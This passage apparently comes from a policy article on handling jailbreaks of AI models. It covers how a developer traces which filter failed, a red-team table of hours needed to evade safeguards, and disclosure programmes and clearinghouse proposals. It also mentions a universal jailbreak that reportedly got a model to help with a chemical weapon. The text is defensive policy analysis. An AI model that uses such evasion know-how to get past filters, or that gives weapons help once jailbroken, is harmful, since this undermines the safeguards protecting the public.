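The developer first checks whether the route is on its map. This one is already there as a disguised request, so the attack tree keeps its structure and only its hours change. If the route had been missing, the developer would ask which mapping method should have found it and look for similar omissions. For example, if the route ran through a new feature missing from the data-flow diagram, the developer would check every other feature released since the diagram was drawn.

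The logs should show which control failed and how. A filter may never have checked the exchange, may have classified it as harmless, or may have flagged it while a fault elsewhere let the answer through. More training examples help only if the filter misclassified the exchange. If every control worked as intended, the requirement is too narrow, and the developer should change it first.

The developer may also be able to check its logs for use of the method before the report. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so Anthropic's 30-day records could cover the whole period since release. A developer that keeps records for 30 days and learns of a year-old jailbreak can't rule out earlier misuse.

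The hypothetical developer should next reassess its other deployments. All four of its channels use the same filters, so the finding changes the entries for the cloud partner and the fine-tuning service even though neither is open. The finding may matter less for a version that relies mainly on vetting its users, as Mythos 5 does. The developer should also test older models, especially any that receive the blocked requests.

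Then the red team measures the evasion cost again. For the fastest member's third useful answer, the results might be:

| | Hours of work | Hours lost to bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 240 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 312 |
| Reported method, before the repair | 20 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 26 |
| Best variation, after the repair | 150 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 198 |

The repair might block 99% of attempts with the reported method, but the chat app would still fall 102 hours short of its 300-hour requirement. The developer can't widen access and has to decide whether even the limited group should keep using the app. It also needs to rerun its harmless test requests, since a filter strict enough to meet the requirement may annoy many honest customers.

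Some discoveries should change a developer's assessment of its safeguards even if nobody has bypassed its own model. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported strong results for its newest classifiers, the AI Security Institute developed a stronger way to search for jailbreaks in closed models, which CNAS says made them easier to find. After a discovery like this, every estimate of how hard safeguards are to evade needs a new test if it was based on older methods. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers monthly to track such changes in attack and defence.

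### Who should hear about a jailbreak?

A developer can update its understanding of how its safeguards can be bypassed only if people tell it what they find. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a reporting channel on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who report one can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

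Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much stricter. Participants need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference reflects outside pressure after the government's order more than the severity of the risks.

Many developers have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it got the model to help with a chemical weapon,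 and received only an automated reply.

Legal risk may discourage developers from responding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a danger could help someone sue the company for negligence. Researchers also have legal worries, because looking for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

There is more reason to keep jailbreaks secret than most software flaws. Variations of a jailbreak may still work after the developer fixes the original, and the same method may work on another company's model. Publishing a software flaw lets thousands of organisations protect their own computers, but usually only the developer can fix a jailbreak, so the exact prompt is of little use to other defenders.

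Requiring permanent silence about a bypass also has drawbacks. Other affected companies may never get a warning, and officials can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly developers fix them. Researchers who dislike the terms may post what they have found. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse coordinate disclosure. It would grade each report and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could describe the work publicly and receive a reward funded by the developers. The proposal follows the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988. A tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends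 reports of AI flaws to that centre, but it relies on developers choosing to respond.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other models and authorise publication. Officials could then act on evidence they had checked themselves, which they seem to have lacked in June. However, researchers outside the United States may not want to give a working jailbreak to an American intelligence agency, so an independent body would probably hear from more of them.

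The rule that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for bounties would settle much of this dispute, because it keeps prompts secret but lets researchers eventually describe their work. Customers, officials and other assessors mainly need to know which versions a bypass affected, how severe it was and how long the repair took, and publishing those details seldom helps an attacker much. A deadline is still necessary, because a company could otherwise keep a finding secret by never declaring it fixed. The hypothetical developer promises to acknowledge each report within two days. After 90 days, the researcher may publish everything except the method, even if the repair is unfinished.
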